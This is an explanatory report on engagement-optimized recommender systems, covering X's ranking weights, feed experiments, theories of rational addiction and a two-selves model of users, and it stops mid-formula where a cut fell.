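# Engagement-optimized recommender systems and the gap between what people click and what they want on reflection

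## How feeds are ranked, and three meanings of "what people want"

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. Unlike a search engine, it needs no query, so a person who opens YouTube, TikTok, Facebook or X sees a list right away. The technique grew out of the collaborative filtering of the 1990s, which uses the pattern that people who liked one thing also liked another. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) lists its current uses, which include social media, news, music and video streaming, shopping and advertising.

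The large social feeds use engagement-based ranking, which orders items mainly by how much engagement each is likely to get from the user. Engagement means any action a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment, a repost or time spent watching. Researchers usually compare this ranking with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Critics say that engagement-based ranking serves people's momentary wants at the expense of what they would want if they thought about it. Some people who study AI go further and treat these feeds as an early, very large trial of a machine built to satisfy human preferences. Judging either claim requires knowing what the software computes and being clear about what "want" means.

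### From a few thousand posts to one feed

The system first gathers candidate items. For each candidate, a model trained on past behavior then estimates the chance that this particular user will take each of several actions. A formula multiplies every estimate by a weight and adds up the results, and the system sorts the candidates by their totals. In symbols, with *p* for a predicted probability and *w* for a weight:

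score = *w*(like) × *p*(like) + *w*(reply) × *p*(reply) + *w*(copy link) × *p*(copy link) + …

Suppose three posts compete for the top of one user's feed, and the model predicts three actions.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of copying the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| A stranger's provocative remark about an election | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
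| A guide to claiming a tax refund | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

If the company gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply and a copied link weights of 2 each, the photo ranks first with 0.30 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.35, ahead of the election remark at 0.30 and the tax guide at 0.22. If it raises the weight of replies to 10 and copied links to 5, the election remark ranks first with 1.13, ahead of the photo at 0.525 and the tax guide at 0.45. With weights of 1, 2 and 20, the tax guide ranks first with 1.12, ahead of the election remark at 0.48 and the photo at 0.44.

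The user's habits and predicted behavior are the same in all three cases. Only the weights, which the company chooses, differ. Weights can also be negative. If the user has a 5 percent chance of hiding the election remark, and the formula gives hiding a weight of −20, the remark loses a full point and drops from first place to last under the second set of weights. "The feed shows people what they engage with" is true of every version, so it is little help in predicting which post comes first.

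Outsiders can follow how X, formerly Twitter, ranks posts in some detail because the company has put much of its code on GitHub. X says its "For You" feed draws on accounts the user follows and a worldwide pool of other posts, with one model predicting engagement for both. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the company added the working weights on 13 August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned developer's guide to that release, written after going through the code with AI help, traces a single request. The system collects a few thousand candidate posts and makes about sixty predictions for each, including whether the viewer will like, reply, quote, follow the author, mute, block or report, and how many seconds the viewer will spend looking. A weighted sum of these predictions and some later adjustments narrow the candidates to 50 posts, of which the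 viewer gets 35. The other 15 are spares, since some posts fail the visibility checks that come after ranking.

X's ranking algorithm gives a like a weight of 0.5, a repost about 1 and a follow about 4. Replies, quotes and shares by private message each get about 5, and copying a post's link gets about 20. These figures come from Business Insider's reading of the code, as reported by Hutchinson (2026) in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, and they agree with the developer's guide where the two overlap.

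The formula multiplies each weight by the probability that this viewer will take the action, not by the number of people who have taken it. A report has a weight of −234 and a like has a weight of 0.5, which led to the mistaken claim that one report cancels 468 likes. If the chance that this viewer will report the post is one in ten thousand, the post loses 0.023 points, roughly what a 5 percent chance of a like adds. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out, citing the code's own comments, that rare actions need large weights to have any influence.

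Effort probably matters as well. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day-long workshop of 18 people, most from companies that run large feeds. Participants had generally found that longer, more effortful and more deliberate actions did more for retention, meaning whether users keep coming back over weeks, months or years. A long comment counted for more than a short one, and following an author or bookmarking a post also ranked high. But nobody at the workshop had a settled method for finding the weights that maximize retention, so every such formula involves some judgment. Experiments precise enough to find those weights must be large and long, so a company can try only a few combinations. Records of ordinary use are plentiful, but they mix the effect of the weights with differences between users that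 the company cannot see.

X also adjusts the sum before ranking posts. The system multiplies the score of a post from an unfollowed account by 0.75. It cuts an author's second post in the same feed to 62.5 percent of its score and the third to about 44 percent, and a late step separates similar posts. Another rule can lift a little-seen post by a small account to around the fifteenth slot. Predicted engagement still dominates the ranking of large feeds, but Cunningham and colleagues note that full ranking formulas often have hundreds of such extra terms.

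### Four things a company can maximize

"Platforms maximize engagement" is ambiguous in a way that has confused a good deal of the public argument. The workshop report separates four levels at which a company pursues an objective:

- **The company goal.** Managers judge the whole company, or a large team, by totals such as daily active users, revenue or the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts.
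- **The long-term team goal.** Over six to twelve months, a team compares users who received its changes with a holdout, a random group of users whom the company keeps on the older version.
- **The launch test.** An experiment of a week or two, often on clicks and views, informs the decision on whether a change goes out to everyone.
- **The ranking formula.** For one user and one item, the software computes the weighted sum described above.

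When the software sorts a feed, it maximizes only the formula. A company may include predicted clicks in the formula because managers believe that clicks bring people back, and remove them if that turns out to be wrong. An executive who says "we optimize for long-term value" and a critic who says "the code rewards clicks" can both be right, because the executive is describing the top of this list and the critic is describing the bottom.

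The levels can also conflict. Facebook kept a random group of users on a version of its ranking with fewer "quality" terms, which demote things like clickbait and pages that exist mainly to carry advertisements. After one month those users were more active on most measures, with about 0.4 percent more posts viewed, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. A launch test would therefore have favored dropping the quality terms, even though the longer comparison favored keeping them. This is one company's internal result, and it measures activity, which is not the same as what people want. It does show that critics of engagement need to specify which level they mean. A company that cares about its own long-run numbers has a reason to fix a fault in the formula or the two-week test, but it has much less reason to act if retention itself is a poor guide because people return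 out of habit as well as satisfaction.

### From clicks to watch time to surveys

The targets in the formula have changed several times. YouTube once ranked for clicks, which favored misleading titles because viewers click before they can see what a video contains. In 2012 the company switched to a combination of clicks and watch time, and it later reported that clicks fell in the short term while retention rose in the long term. But watch time counts an hour the viewer regrets the same as an hour the viewer values. YouTube later asked viewers what they thought of particular videos. Most people never answer these item-level surveys (questions to a user about one item), so the company trained a model to predict what everyone else would have said. A 2019 paper describes how those predictions are used in the ranking.

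Instagram and Twitter moved from chronological order to predicted engagement in 2016. Facebook, which already ranked its feed, announced in 2018 that it would favor "meaningful social interactions", reasoning that people gain more from exchanges with friends and family than from scrolling past videos. The new formula gave more weight to actions such as comments and reshares, but people also comment when they are furious. By 2021 Facebook had stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, and two other companies at the workshop said that they too ranked political and health material differently from other content.

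Each of these targets was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that nobody can measure directly. The history partly supports both sides of the dispute. Companies did notice when a proxy went wrong, and they changed it, sometimes even when this hurt the business in the short term. But most of the replacements also measured behavior, and companies considered whether users came back when choosing them. Surveys are the main exception, and the report later discusses whether they work better than observing behavior.

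### The large feeds in 2026

X's ranking formula is public and keeps changing. When Twitter first published ranking code in 2023, the formula used ten predictions. These included whether a user would retweet a tweet, reply to it or stay on it for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing found that important parameters were missing from that release. The 2026 version makes about six times as many predictions and includes its weights.

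Reading time counted for little in the August weights. Each predicted second of viewing added 0.004, so a post needed about two minutes of expected attention to match a like predicted with certainty. In October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, said that the company was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading, though IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) called the effect on users' feeds uncertain. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads each release with an AI model's help, put the weight on a predicted "not interested" at −43.2 in August and −55.72 by early December, with a like now at 0.708. These figures are one person's reading of the code, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* also observed that ranking weights change often, and noted that Twitter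 had already revised its 2023 file once.

Published weights show how much a predicted reply counts, but not why the model predicts that a particular user will reply to a particular post. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, expresses doubt that releasing part of the code brings clarity, partly because it is hard to tell what role X's Grok model plays in choosing posts.

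The detailed public evidence on the other large feeds is older. According to the record that Cunningham and colleagues assembled, which runs to 2023, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram all ranked mainly by predicted engagement but also used quality scores and predicted survey answers. Five of the seven companies at the workshop said they already used item-level surveys. According to press reports from December 2021, TikTok's formula combined predictions of how long a user would watch a video and whether the user would like or comment on it. The Cunningham record does not include any of these companies' exact weights for 2026, so confident statements about what TikTok's or Instagram's algorithm currently rewards deserve some suspicion.

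### Revealed, stated and reflective preference

Engagement-based ranking takes behavior as evidence of what people want. Economists call this revealed preference, and their theory of it goes back to the American economist Paul Samuelson in 1938. If a shopper buys basket A when basket B was also within her budget, her choice reveals that she prefers A to B. The theory also requires her choices to be consistent, so she should not buy B at other prices when she could still afford A. Samuelson wanted to base the theory of demand on observable behavior alone. Economists use the idea to test whether choices are consistent, to predict how demand will respond to a price, and to estimate the value of things that nobody sells. For example, what visitors spend on traveling to a park gives some indication of what the park is worth to them.

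A choice reveals a preference only among the options available and given what the chooser knew at the time, and a feed meets these conditions poorly. A shopper compares priced goods, whereas a person scrolling sees one post after another, picked by the system, and learns what a video contains by watching it. Even perfectly consistent choices show only what a person tends to choose. We need a further assumption to conclude that the choice is good for the person or that the person would endorse it. Milli and colleagues describe engagement-based ranking as optimizing for revealed preferences in the loose sense that the system treats engagement with a post as a sign that the user wants to see it.

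Stated preference is what a person says when asked. Those researchers asked Twitter users whether they wanted to see tweets like a particular one when they used the service. Such answers depend on how the question is worded. Participants in the 2024 workshop had often seen clear differences between responses to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?"

Reflective preference, which some studies call the "ideal" preference, is what a person wants on consideration, for themselves and over time. Researchers can't read it directly from a usage log or a survey form. They often use survey answers as the nearest substitute, on the ground that answering a question takes more thought than scrolling, but those answers can fail to match reflective preference, so it helps to distinguish the two. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*,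 similarly separates behavior, preference and value, and warns that treating them as interchangeable leads people to confuse engagement with welfare.

All three can differ for the same person. A man opens a video service after dinner and watches clips of kitchen accidents until half past midnight. His revealed preference is for more clips. When an on-screen survey asks what he would like to see, he ticks "documentaries", as he usually does, though he abandoned the last four he started within ten minutes. That is his stated preference, and it partly reflects the sort of person he likes to think he is. On Sunday, he thinks over how he spends his evenings and decides he wants to watch half an hour of comedy with his wife and then go to bed. This is his preference on reflection, and a system that learned from his clicks or his survey answers would miss it. Part of what he wants is to turn the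 service off, and no item that a ranking formula can score corresponds to that.

The clips and the Sunday conclusion differ partly in how he arrived at them. Psychologists use "System 1" for fast, automatic, often emotional responses and "System 2" for slow, effortful deliberation. Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made the terms familiar. They refer to ways of deciding, not parts of the brain, and one person can shift from one to the other within a minute. They also don't indicate whether a choice was good. System 1 lets people laugh at a joke or recognize a friend's distress, and a person can deliberate carefully and still choose badly.

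A click after long thought and a click on reflex look the same in the data. In a position paper, Lerman argues that ranking on behavior still favors reflexive responses, because they are more frequent and more alike from person to person, which makes them easier to predict. The paper does not measure this effect, but a mathematical model of a user with two selves, discussed below, makes the argument more precise.

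People disagree about whether ranking by predicted engagement gives users what they want on reflection and, where it doesn't, why. Some argue that users' daily choices, made with other apps a tap away, are the best available evidence of what they want, and better than a critic's opinion of what they ought to want. Many critics respond that engagement largely records impulse, so a system that learns from it serves a person's impulsive side at the expense of the deliberate one. Others think much of the harm would remain even if systems judged each person's wants more accurately, because it comes from what users do to one another and from what the market rewards.

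## The case that engagement shows what people want

Defenders of engagement-based ranking trust what people do over what they say in surveys, because doing something means giving up alternatives. An hour on a video service is an hour not spent sleeping, cooking or talking to anyone, whereas ticking "documentaries" on a survey takes a second and commits nobody to watching one. People also have reasons to shade their answers, since they like to look serious, to themselves as much as to the company. Someone who works on Netflix's recommender system gave a typical example in an online discussion: viewers say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch reality shows about crime. A defender would say that these viewers want the crime shows and merely like the idea of wanting documentaries.

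Behavior also reveals tastes that people can't put into words. A woman who has never heard of tool restoration can't ask for it, but she may watch to the end when a man on YouTube cleans up a rusted vise, and a system that records this can find her more videos like it. Platformer's *How the chronological feed is making a comeback*, a newsletter article critical of European rules on feeds, credits the growth of Facebook, YouTube and TikTok to algorithms that learned to predict people's interests better than they could themselves. ETCentric's *Automated News Feed May Be Good for Facebook and Users* (2021) drew a similar conclusion from leaked Facebook documents. This conflates predicting what people will watch with knowing what they want, because a model can predict what a man will watch at midnight better than he can and still be wrong about what he wants. But the argument is strong as an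 account of how people discover unfamiliar things, since a survey can only cover what its writer has thought of.

Overruling people's choices for their own good is paternalism, and defenders of engagement optimization ask what entitles a critic, an engineer or a regulator to do it. Few people propose to stop adults from reading trash or staying up too late. A company that ranked "mindless" videos lower would hurt people who wanted something mindless after a long day.

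The objection is strongest against a feed imposed on users. It is weaker against the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to let each user decide whether to opt out of personalized recommendations. Platformer still calls the requirement "vibes-based regulation", because users have had a chronological option many times and have mostly avoided it. But few people use feed controls of any kind, so their avoidance of this one is hard to interpret. The existing ranking isn't a neutral baseline either, because a company that decides a reply is worth ten likes has already made a judgment on its users' behalf.

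### The challenge from Netflix

The remark about documentaries came from an argument over measurement. *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, which Vendrov and Nixon wrote for effective altruists (people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good), had said that the big recommender systems optimize for easily measured numbers, such as clicks and time spent, that correlate only weakly with what users care about. It said systems should aim for what users would want with more information and more time to deliberate, which is close to reflective preference.

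Vendrov and Nixon asked why nobody had built such a system, since in an efficient market some firm should already have taken any large profit available. Either these systems aren't worth much money, or they are very hard to build, or they depend on research that would benefit everyone and that no single firm wants to pay for. Vendrov and Nixon favored a mix of the last two explanations. They expected companies to invest heavily once somebody showed that the idea worked, but they put the chance that their model was badly wrong at about 30 percent. They later added a note conceding that the evidence of concrete harm from recommender systems was "quite weak and speculative".

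The Netflix employee suggested another explanation, that the systems may already be aligned with users in the basic sense that people would surely choose Netflix's or YouTube's recommendations over a random selection. But the employee did not know what "aligned" meant beyond that or how anyone would measure it, and without a measure nobody can tell whether a change is progress. If Netflix recommended what people said they wanted and more of them canceled, it would be unclear whether their true preference was not to have Netflix. The company also earns its money from subscriptions, not hours of viewing, so if people pay for what they want, its interests and theirs should coincide.

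One reader rejected even the comparison with random selection. This reader had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more time on the site than the reader wanted, and proposed as a minimal standard that a system is aligned if the user is better off because it exists. Another suggested that Netflix could check its data to see whether the people who say it improves their lives are also the ones who keep watching because of autoplay, or give less weight to ratings from late in a long session and see whether people start searching for things to watch on their own.

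These replies answer part of the challenge. Researchers can test whether a service leaves people "better off because it exists" by paying a random group to give it up for a month and comparing them with everyone else. The employee's question about cancellations is harder, and critics who appeal to reflective preference need to answer it. But even if nobody has a good measure of what people want, that doesn't justify using engagement as one. The point about subscriptions also doesn't apply well to social feeds. A Netflix customer can decide away from the screen whether the service is worth the monthly charge, but Facebook and TikTok are free, so their users never face that decision.

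### What happens when a company turns ranking off

The best evidence for the defenders comes from experiments that compare ranked feeds with chronological ones, a harder test than comparing them with random selection. In 2014 Facebook studied users who had chosen its "most recent" setting, varying how long their feeds stayed chronological before ranking resumed. The longer the feed stayed chronological, the more their time on it, their posting and their visits to Facebook fell, even though they had chosen that order. The internal report, titled "Feed ranking is good", concluded that without ranking "Facebook would probably be shrinking", according to Washington Post reporting quoted by Platformer.

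Facebook tested a semi-chronological feed again in 2018. Time spent was down 3 percent after 10 days and still falling when the test ended, as Cunningham and colleagues report from leaked company documents.

*Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) describes a leaked report on what may be the same test. In February 2018, a researcher almost entirely turned off ranking for 0.05 percent of users. *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (Techdirt, 2021) relays the findings that people interacted much less, hid 50 percent more posts and saw twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented there. Facebook normally ranks such posts lower because users complain about them. Yet people also spent more time scrolling in search of something interesting and saw more advertisements, and Facebook made more money.

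If this was one test, users must have scrolled the feed for longer while spending slightly less time on Facebook overall. That is possible, though neither account confirms it. The extra scrolling is a problem for anyone who treats time spent as a sign of approval, because people apparently took longer when the feed was worse. It is much less of a problem for defenders of ranking. The hidden posts suggest that users missed the algorithm, and Facebook kept ranking its feed even though turning ranking off had brought in more revenue.

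Twitter's comparison ran much longer. In 2016 the company began keeping a group of users on a chronological timeline, and Bandy and Lazovich (2023), in *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, studied a month of records from November 2021. About five years in, when any annoyance at an unfamiliar layout should have worn off, the chronological group had roughly 38 percent fewer impressions (showings of a tweet) a day. Each tweet they saw was about 8 percent more likely to be insulting or otherwise close to breaking the rules, but they saw so many fewer tweets that their total exposure to such material was about a third lower (0.62 × 1.08 = 0.67).

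Several other companies told the 2024 workshop that they too had kept users on chronological feeds and seen less time spent and lower retention for months or years. Meta's experiments around the 2020 US election also found a drop in use. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham (2023), the workshop report's lead author, concludes that platforms rank by engagement because it makes users more likely to return. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes slides from May 2018 in which a Facebook employee asks "Is Ranking Good?", answers "Probably", and calls the evidence for it "extensive, and nearly universal".

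The comparisons have limits. Users in the main group got the full ranking formula, including terms for quality, so engagement predictions alone can't explain why they stayed. The "chronological" feeds usually had some filters too. And the experiments measured effects only on the people whose feeds changed, not on their friends or on the people who write the posts.

The employee raised a related doubt in the same slides. Ranking pushes posts from people with whom a user shares no interests far down the feed, the employee argued, so accepting a weak friendship has almost no downside. On this account, users accept friends they barely care about, and then share less that is personal. Other employees disagreed in the comments. If the argument is right, a user who switches to chronological order gets every post from hundreds of acquaintances whom ranking made it easy to add. The experiment then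 shows how a chronological feed performs in a network that formed under ranking, and such a feed could do better in a network that formed without it.

A more basic problem is that people can use a service less without liking it less. One Platformer reader noted that a chronological feed lets people catch up on the day's posts and log off, while a ranked feed keeps finding more, which hides that they have caught up. A user who read everything new in 20 minutes and left satisfied would add as much to Twitter's 38 percent as one who left bored. Retention is harder to explain away, because a satisfied user who has caught up should return the next day, and in Facebook's 2014 test people came back less often. A critic of ranking has to explain why people would keep returning to something that serves them badly.

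### Why a company might correct its own mistakes

Defenders also think that the need to keep users coming back solves much of the problem of bad proxies. A misleading title gets a click today, but a viewer who feels cheated often enough will leave. So a company that wants people to stay for years has to care whether they are satisfied, and it doesn't need an outsider to define satisfaction. YouTube's move from clicks to watch time, which reduced clicks and improved retention, fits this account.

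The Facebook holdout described earlier also supports this case. Cutting back the quality terms raised activity at first but had lowered it after two years. The terms that mattered most were those against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements, both of which waste users' time in a way they are likely to notice.

YouTube saw a similar reversal much sooner. It lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, and after three weeks watch time was down 0.5 percent. By three months, watch time had recovered and risen relative to a holdout group.

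Facebook has also accepted a far larger loss. In late 2017 it demoted viral videos, which cut use by around 50 million hours a day, according to AdExchanger's *Facebook Time Spent Falls, Daily Users Decline In North America*. That is about two minutes for each of the 1.4 billion people who then used Facebook daily. Daily users in the United States and Canada fell by 700,000 in the same quarter, though the drop may be unrelated to the ranking change. An executive who cared only about that quarter's minutes would not have made the change. It is less clear whether the change later improved retention enough to make up for the lost time.

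The self-correction argument is right about faults that annoy people, but a company can take a long time to detect their effects. Facebook needed two years to see that its quality terms were helping, and the people who adjust the ranking often work to shorter deadlines. Cunningham notes that individual teams frequently have targets for short-run engagement, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a university technology policy group, reports that companies often tie performance reviews to engagement. A manager may know that clickbait eventually drives people away and still have a bonus that depends on results over the next six months.

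Toxic posts are a harder test than clickbait. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from a random group of people on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. These users spent less time on the three services and saw fewer advertisements. They also posted less toxic material themselves, and some of their time went to social media that the extension didn't cover. On a strict revealed-preference view, they had wanted the toxic posts. A company that reduced toxicity when its rivals didn't would lose users' time and advertising to them, at least at first. Six weeks may be too short to settle the matter, since YouTube's loss took up to three months to reverse, but no one has shown that a similar recovery follows when toxicity falls.

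Evidence that retention tracks satisfaction is also mostly indirect. When Facebook moved to "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by only 0.5 percent against a holdout. Companies at the workshop agreed that most ranking changes shift satisfaction survey answers too little for even a large experiment to detect. So the argument rests largely on cases where a company demoted content that seemed low-quality and people used the service more in the long run. Those cases are real, but people may also return for reasons that have little to do with satisfaction.

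### Habit and rational addiction

Habit could also explain why people keep returning. Someone who opens an app 40 times a day, often without noticing, scores very well on retention. If habit can bring people back to a service they would be better off without, a company can pass all its own long-run tests and still serve its users badly.

Economists have a well-known defense here. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argued that even strong addictions are usually rational, in the sense that addicts look ahead and follow a consistent plan to get the most out of life as they see it. In their model a person's well-being *u* at any moment depends on present consumption of the habit-forming good, *c*, on everything else the person buys, *y*, and on a stock of past consumption, *S*:

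*u*(*t*) = *u*[*y*(*t*), *c*(*t*), *S*(*t*)], where *S* changes at the rate *c*(*t*) − δ*S*(*t*)

δ is the rate at which the stock of past consumption fades. If a tenth of the stock fades each day, someone who watches 30 minutes of video daily holds it steady at 300 minutes. With a harmful good, a larger stock makes the person worse off. A rational consumer takes this into account and consumes the good only if the enjoyment is worth the money spent plus the damage to future well-being and earnings.

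Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted if consuming more now leads that person to consume more later. In the simplest version of the model this happens when

(σ + 2δ) × α<sub>cS</sub> > −α<sub>SS</sub>

σ is how heavily the person discounts the future, and α<sub>cS</sub> is how much a bigger stock adds to the pull of one more unit now. The right-hand side is how fast the harm from extra stock rises as the stock grows. Impatience raises the left-hand side, so people who care little about the future are more easily addicted to harmful things. If the effect is strong enough, there is a tipping point. Consumption falls to zero below it and climbs above it, perhaps to a high and steady level. A few stressful months can push someone past that point, and the habit then continues after the stress ends.

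In this model, a man who scrolls every night because he scrolled the night before has made no mistake, since he foresaw the habit and judged it worth having. Becker and Murphy apply the same analysis to jogging and religion, where hardly anyone treats repetition as a sign of harm. Critics had objected that addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy replied that misery often leads people to addiction, and that addicts would be even unhappier if someone took away what they were addicted to. This might be true of a lonely person who spends hours on TikTok.

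They also had some evidence that addicts look ahead. By one estimate they cite, cigarette consumption per person 11 years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking was 34 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 dropped by more than a third between 1964 and 1975, even though smoking-related diseases were decades away for them.

"Rational" has a weaker meaning here than it seems to. The model allows any degree of impatience, even ignoring the future entirely, and Becker and Murphy themselves wonder whether someone who does that should be called rational. A person's plan can be consistent even if they would not endorse it after thinking it over.

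The usual answer to them goes further and denies that the plan is consistent. In *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001), Gruber and Köszegi compared the dates when US states passed cigarette tax increases with the dates when the taxes took effect. Smoking fell between the two dates, before anyone paid the higher tax, so smokers do look ahead. But people can look ahead and still be unable to stick to a plan.

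Suppose a woman gives everything after today half the weight she gives to today. An extra hour of video on Friday night would bring her 6 units of enjoyment that night and 10 units of tiredness on Saturday. On Monday, both are in the future, so she counts the enjoyment as 3 and the tiredness as 5, and plans to go to bed instead. On Friday, she counts the enjoyment as 6 and the tiredness still as 5, so she watches. She may have foreseen this on Monday and hated the thought. Becker and Murphy's consumer would never reverse a decision this way unless something new had happened.

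Gruber and Köszegi built this kind of inconsistency into Becker and Murphy's model and found that they could not tell from their smoking data which version was right. The two versions have very different implications for welfare. If smokers are consistent, a tax should cover only the harm they do to others, but if they are inconsistent, it should also cover "internalities", the harm that people do to their later selves. Gruber and Köszegi put that harm at around $30 a pack, about 100 times the harm to others, and calculated that even modest inconsistency would justify a tax at least a dollar higher.

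A record of who returned to a feed has the same limitation, because a contented regular and a person who breaks the same resolution every night can leave identical logs. Gruber and Köszegi pointed to a different kind of evidence, smokers who say they want to quit, fail, and look for devices to help them stop. Someone whose plans stayed consistent over time would have no use for such a device. The reader who kept trying to switch off YouTube's recommendations was looking for one, and researchers have since measured how common such struggles are among social media users.

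## The case that engagement serves the impulsive self

Even a well-meaning company that learns from behavior can misread a user who keeps scrolling despite repeatedly resolving to stop. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain the problem with a bowl of potato chips. A party guest empties the bowl without quite meaning to. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills it, while the guest is hoping someone will move it out of reach. The host means well but makes things worse, because how much the guest ate is poor evidence of how much the guest wanted to eat.

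Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately leave advertising out of their mathematical model, although critics often blame it for the harm because it rewards companies for holding users' attention. The company in the model wants only to make its users as well off as possible, but it can't observe how well off they are. It observes how long they stay, assumes they stay because the feed is good for them, and picks whatever content keeps them longest. If users still end up worse off, changing the business model would not be enough to fix the problem.

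### A user with two selves

The user in the model goes through a feed one item at a time and has an impulsive self and a deliberate self, which the paper labels System 1 and System 2. Four numbers describe the situation:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the deliberate self, for as long as that self wants more.
- *W* is what the time spent on one item would be worth elsewhere, for example asleep or with friends.
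- *q* is the chance that the deliberate self still wants more after an item. The paper calls this the "span" of the content.
- *p* is the content's moreishness, the chance that an item pulls the user on to the next one by impulse.

After each item, the impulsive self reacts first. If the item appealed to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the deliberate self decides whether to stay. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app. It knows the average value of a visit, including the part that impulse will control, and stays away if the user would be worse off for visiting.

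A visit therefore has two stages. In the first, the deliberate self still wants more. Each item has a chance of 1 − *q* of satisfying it, so this stage lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each item is worth *v* − *W* more than the alternative. In the second stage the deliberate self has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to catch the impulsive self. That takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, which bring the deliberate self nothing and each use up time worth *W*. Adding the two stages gives:

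expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the first expression is negative, the user stays away, and both utility and session length are zero.

Moreishness makes the session longer and leaves the user worse off. Suppose that an item in the feed is worth 1.5 to the user, and that the time it takes would be worth 1 if spent elsewhere.

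| Feed | *p* | *q* | Items per visit | Worth to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No impulsive pull | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Some pull | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Strong pull | 0.714 | 0.8 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Slightly stronger pull | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |
| No pull, more lasting interest | 0 | 0.867 | 7.5 | 3.75 |

A company that starts with the first feed can increase session length from 5 items to 7.5 in two ways. It can make the content more moreish, which wipes out the user's gain from the visit, or it can find content that holds the user's considered interest for longer, which makes the visit 50 percent more valuable. Session length rises by 50 percent either way, so the company can't tell from that figure which change it has made.

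If moreishness is the only thing the company can vary, the setting that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with no gain (Proposition 3.1 in the paper). The user comes as long as a visit is worth anything at all, and a little more moreishness makes the visit longer. A company that wants longer sessions therefore keeps increasing moreishness until the user's gain reaches zero. Any further increase makes the user quit, so the company would see engagement climb steadily and then drop suddenly. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who announce that they are deleting their accounts, who are often among the heaviest users.

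This partly explains why people would keep returning to something that serves them badly. In the model, the user returns to the feed with *p* = 0.7, even though it delivers less than a tenth of what the first feed did. Returning shows only that a visit beats staying away, so the company might still be able to offer a much better feed.

### Chips and salad

A company can control "moreishness" only indirectly, through things it can observe, such as the length of videos or the share of posts from strangers. Each choice produces some combination of *p*, *q* and *v* that the company can't observe. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations a company can reach its content manifold, after the mathematical term for a curved surface or its equivalent in more dimensions. Whether optimizing for engagement helps users depends on the shape of this surface. A cook who adjusts salads until people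 eat more of them will probably make better salads, but the same method applied to candy makes candy that is harder to stop eating. In a poster about the work, Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the calculus tutorial with the most views may be the best one, while clickbait can get many views and have little value.

Many things that appeal to impulse are also enjoyable on reflection, so the paper also models content whose value rises with its moreishness. Here *v* = *v*₀ + *kp*, where *k* is the value added per unit of moreishness. For the first feed in the table, with *v*₀ = 1.5 and *k* = 0.8, raising moreishness from zero to 0.5 lengthens the visit from 5 items to 6 and increases its worth to the user from 2.5 to 3.5. Up to this point, engagement is a good guide to the user's benefit. Beyond it, the session keeps getting longer while the user's gain shrinks, until at a moreishness of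 about 0.86 the user goes through nearly 11 items and gets nothing from them. A company that optimizes for session length will therefore go past the point that is best for the user.

According to Proposition 3.2, the best level of moreishness for the user in such a case lies strictly between zero and one. But the paper's proof shows that this is true only if *k* is larger than *W*(1 − *q*), which is 0.2 here. If *k* is smaller, the added enjoyment doesn't make up for the added wasted time, and the user is best off with no moreishness. The other half of the proposition holds either way, and the longest sessions again leave the user with zero.

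The paper then proves a general result. Whenever the feed with the longest sessions is worse for the user than the best available feed, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per item. The second case doesn't depend on impulse. A man with a dripping tap may sit through a ten-part series on plumbing when one good video would have done. Suppose each part is worth 1.1 to him and doing something else is worth 1. His net gain from the series is 1, compared with 2.5 from a feed of five items worth 1.5 each, but the company will prefer the series because it keeps him watching longer. He could have perfect self-control and still lose out, because each part is worth slightly more than doing something else. So even within this model, the conflict between the two selves is only one way engagement can mislead.

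Maximizing engagement does little harm if no available content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. The paper puts a ceiling on the loss. If moreishness never exceeds *m*, and the average value of every available feed is within *d* of some figure *v*₀, then by maximizing engagement the company costs the user at most

2*dT* + *m*(*v*₀ + *d*)/(1 − *m*)

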